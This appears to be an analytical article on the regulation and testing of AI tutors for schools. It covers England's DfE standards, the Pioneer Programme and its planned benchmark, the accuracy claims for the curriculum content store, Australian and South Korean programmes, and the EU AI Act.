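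Suppliers should state what a product is for, including the subject and the learners' age, and back their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". Many education technology companies seem to lack such evidence. In *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, Lucas (2026) reports that a government-funded pilot found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate".

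DfE also expects "sufficient" testing with a realistic range of users and uses, but gives no number of questions and no acceptable error rate. Suppliers should test each new version or model before release, but this test need only cover safety, so a new model could pass it and still follow the textbook less closely than the old one. DfE also says the product should consistently perform as intended, which might cover this if the supplier intended it to follow the textbook closely.

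There is no separate standard for accuracy. The closest rules are in the section on manipulation, under which suppliers' products must not mislead users or show unjustified confidence. A tutor that gives a wrong answer tentatively doesn't clearly break either rule.

The section on cognitive development is much more specific. It says that, by default, a product shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps, ask the student to try something, and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often students get it to do their thinking for them. One sign of this is pasting text into an answer box. A student at Abertay University got past LEA's questions this way.

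These rules particularly affect grounded tutors because textbooks are full of worked examples. A tutor that immediately shows the right example is faithful to the book but doesn't meet the standard. Tutors that meet it will often reply with hints and questions, which the usual faithfulness scores measure poorly.

The DfE barely mentions whether a tutor should match the curriculum. A supplier has to name a subject and an age group, but not a curriculum, an exam board or the year of the exam. A mathematics tutor for 15-year-olds could therefore meet every standard and still teach them to find the lowest point of a curve using derivatives, even if their syllabus doesn't cover them.

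### Eight suppliers and a 2027 deadline

The UK government is also paying for new tutors through its AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme. The tools cover English, mathematics, science and modern foreign languages for pupils in Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15), according to the April 2026 press release *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. The tools must align with the national curriculum, and the government aims to make the successful ones available nationally from 2027. It hopes to reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year.

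Eight suppliers won contracts in June 2026, each worth £300,000 before tax. Google was one of them, but Kenney's *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (2026) reports that PA Consulting replaced it within weeks. The other seven are Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything, Zero Gravity and Medly AI, whose researchers ran the GCSE marking study. Some reports count six suppliers because they include only the British companies in the original group. One of these reports, Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, adds that Pearson is working with Anthropic.

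The contracts pay for research rather than finished tutors. No established product met the full specification, according to the procurement notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The specification includes a digital version of the curriculum, which the government had not yet published. The suppliers will keep the rights to their prototypes, but the government will own the quality standard they help to write and will share it with other companies.

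If the tools arrive in 2027, developers will have to align them with the current national curriculum for the launch, then with the new one when schools switch to it about a year later. The revised GCSEs will follow soon after. It is unclear who will run the programme, because the new prime minister dissolved DSIT in September 2026.

The government plans to run trials in schools to measure how the tools affect learning, and suppliers will report their own results. The trials matter more because suppliers have an interest in the outcome. Susan Acland-Hood, the DfE's most senior official, told MPs that if the tools don't work, "we will not do it". She also said they were for uses outside the classroom, such as homework support, according to Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. The Tutors' Association objects that there may be no educator present when a child uses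 them. This is a reasonable worry about accuracy as well as safety, since students in the university studies often used their AI tutors in the evening, when few staff were available to correct mistakes.

Teachers are also sceptical. In a National Education Union survey of members in English state schools, 14% supported AI tutoring and 49% opposed it (Kenney, *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*). Researchers warned in December that the evidence for AI tutors was "lacking" (Tes, *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths*, 2026). Ben Williamson, an education researcher, argues that the plan to move from prototypes to pilots to a national standard leaves little room for public debate about whether schools should use AI tutors at all (Downes, *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, 2026).

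### The planned national benchmark

To compare tutors, the government is developing a "sovereign benchmark", a set of realistic classroom situations with rules for scoring an AI's responses. It is meant to test whether tutoring is effective, safe and aligned with the curriculum. The government's page *AI Classroom Tutors*, archived in July 2026, listed the project as still in its "Discovery" phase, with a taskforce of experts in place and teachers helping to write the situations and scoring criteria. Booth's *Randstad returns* reports that the government had hired the recruitment agency Randstad, under a two-month contract worth £900,000, to find hundreds of teachers for this work.

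(DfE awarded a different contract in August for standards on how *teachers* should use AI. The headline of Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) makes the two easy to confuse.)

The benchmark's first purpose is to check that the technology behind a tool meets minimum standards before a trial. The government says the benchmark isn't currently meant to show schools which tools are suitable.

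The benchmark could test the language model alone or the complete tutor, and the government's description mentions both. A test of the model alone would be quick to repeat whenever a new model came out, which is one of the aims. But it would miss faults in the rest of the system, such as a scanning error in the textbook, a failed search or an outdated syllabus. Finding those faults would require the complete tutor to answer the same questions using its own source collection.

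A tutor also needs to fit the exam board's requirements as well as the national curriculum. Year 10 pupils are usually preparing for GCSEs, and exam boards define command words differently. A benchmark could check that a tutor teaches the right topics without checking that its explanations would earn full marks from a board such as AQA.

### The content store and the 92% figure

In August 2024 the UK government announced a "content store", a library of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and other material in a form that AI developers can use. The announcement, *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech*, reported that giving models this kind of data could raise accuracy from 67% to 92%. According to a contract notice published that October (Contracts Finder, 2024), the government wanted the store because it had found that standard language models weren't aligned with national standards or ready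 for schools.

Those figures come from a test of marking, not tutoring. The AI company Faculty built a trial tool to mark the writing of Year 4 pupils, who are eight or nine, and describes the work in the UK government's *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024). To test the tool, Faculty had a GPT model write 47 sentences, each with one mistake in spelling, punctuation or grammar. To succeed, the tool had to find the mistake's exact position and match it to the right National Curriculum category.

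The first version relied on LanguageTool, an ordinary proofreading program, to find mistakes. Faculty then improved the tool in three stages.

| Version | Right | Wrong place or category | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageTool finds the mistakes | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| GPT also looks for mistakes | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| Better rules for matching mistakes to the curriculum | 38 | 7 | 2 |
| Fuller curriculum definitions and better location of mistakes | 43 | 4 | 0 |

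The government compares the second version with the last. (Faculty gives the second version's accuracy as 67% in one table, although 30 out of 47 is 64%.) The second version already sorted mistakes into curriculum categories, so it wasn't a model working without curriculum data. Of the 13 extra successes, eight came with better rules in ordinary program code. Some of these rules used curriculum content, such as a list of the prefixes pupils should know. The other five came with fuller definitions for the model and a better way of locating mistakes, which Faculty didn't test separately.

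Faculty also used the 47 sentences to improve the tool, so the 92% probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. The tool did slightly worse on longer texts. Since every sentence contained a mistake, the test couldn't measure how often the tool would wrongly correct a sentence that had none.

Faculty also tested supplying the curriculum itself, which is more relevant to tutors. Given the full text, the models often couldn't match a mistake to any requirement, and when they did, the match was almost always wrong or inconsistent. This also cost about seven times as much. Retrieval was cheaper but often returned unrelated passages, because the search matched the subject of the pupil's essay instead of the mistakes in it. Faculty got better results by rewriting each requirement as a short entry with a category, a school year, a description and examples. The test is therefore better evidence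 for preparing curriculum documents carefully than for giving them to a model as they are. All the models tested are now several generations old.

In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the store's pilot had ended and that the public version would contain no pupils' work (Parallel Parliament's *Pupils* (2026)). Developers have been able to download material since that month through DfE's *AIECS Public Serving API* (2026). DfE credits the content to government bodies, the Education Endowment Foundation and Oak National Academy, which produces lesson materials. None of them is an exam board, so developers have to get GCSE specifications and mark schemes elsewhere.

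The Pioneer suppliers can use the store. DfE also gives five other organisations technical help with it until December 2026. Their projects can't involve AI tutors or chatbots for pupils (DfE's *Advanced Support Programme*), so they won't produce direct evidence on whether the store makes tutors more reliable.

### Chatbots in Australia and AI textbooks in South Korea

Two Australian states built their own chatbots. South Australia first tried EdChat, which it developed with Microsoft, in eight secondary schools in 2023. New South Wales began a trial of NSWEduChat in 16 public schools in early 2024 and opened it to public school students from Year 5 up in late 2025. NSWEduChat answers only questions about school and education and is designed to ask guiding questions instead of writing a student's essay.

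A state that runs the chatbot itself has direct control over filtering and student data. Public accounts of the two trials focus on filtering, student data and saving teachers' time, and give little evidence of how often the answers were right. A filter for school topics also can't distinguish between syllabuses, such as the old and new mathematics courses in New South Wales.

South Korea checked content much more directly. Its AI digital textbooks were teaching software from commercial publishers that gave pupils exercises at their own level and reported their progress to teachers. Government reviewers approved 76 titles in English, mathematics and computer science before schools began using them in March 2025.

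The programme lasted only a few months in its original form. Teachers, parents and pupils complained of factual errors, technical faults and extra work, and critics blamed a development schedule much shorter than that for printed textbooks. In August 2025 the National Assembly downgraded the software from official textbooks to supplementary material, and the number of schools using it fell by about half. The government had changed in June, so the downgrade wasn't purely a judgement on quality. Still, the complaints suggest that official approval doesn't guarantee correct content. Approving a tutor would be harder, because reviewers can't read all its answers in advance as they can with a textbook.

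### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these are systems for:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to schools and courses
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- detecting cheating in tests

A tutor that only answers questions isn't on this list. It has to make clear that it is an AI, but the Act sets no standard for its explanations. A tutor that marks students' work and uses the results to choose the next topic is probably high-risk. A marking system like the one for the Higher School Certificate probably would be too, if a company offered it in the EU. The Act exempts systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals, and a tutor that records each student's weaknesses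 may well be profiling them.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't set a figure for accuracy, but providers must declare the level in the instructions. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, the accuracy requirement would apply to a tutor that also marks homework but not to one that only answers questions, even if both repeated the same misprint to a student.

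### What each regime would catch

Suppose a GCSE student asks an AI tutor three questions. The tutor answers the first with dangerous advice about dieting and the second with a misprint copied from the textbook. For the third, it finds the lowest point of a curve correctly, but uses derivatives. The table shows how each regime would probably treat similar mistakes.

| Regime | Dangerous advice | False answer | True answer, wrong for the course |
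|---|---|---|---|
| England's standards | Filters and alerts should catch it | No direct check | No check, unless the supplier claims to follow the course |
| England's planned benchmark | Likely, in the situations it covers | Only if it tests the tutor with its own textbook | Only if the situations specify the course |
| Australian state chatbots | Filters should catch most cases | Depends on a student or teacher noticing | Depends on a student or teacher noticing |
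| South Korean textbook approval | Likely, in fixed content | Possible, but errors seem to have got through | Likely, in fixed content |
| EU, tutor that only answers | No high-risk duties apply | No accuracy duty | No check |
| EU, tutor that also marks | Risk management should cover it | Possible, through the accuracy duty | Only if the provider's measure of accuracy includes it |

The misprint is hard to catch because a good model would probably answer that question correctly without the book. The derivative answer contains nothing false, so a tester has to know which course the student is taking to catch it.

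Schools in England can make some use of the existing standards by asking suppliers to name the exam board, specification and exam year in the product's stated purpose. DfE's rule on evidence then applies to that claim. Schools can also reasonably ask to see results from questions where a method from a later course would also give the right answer.
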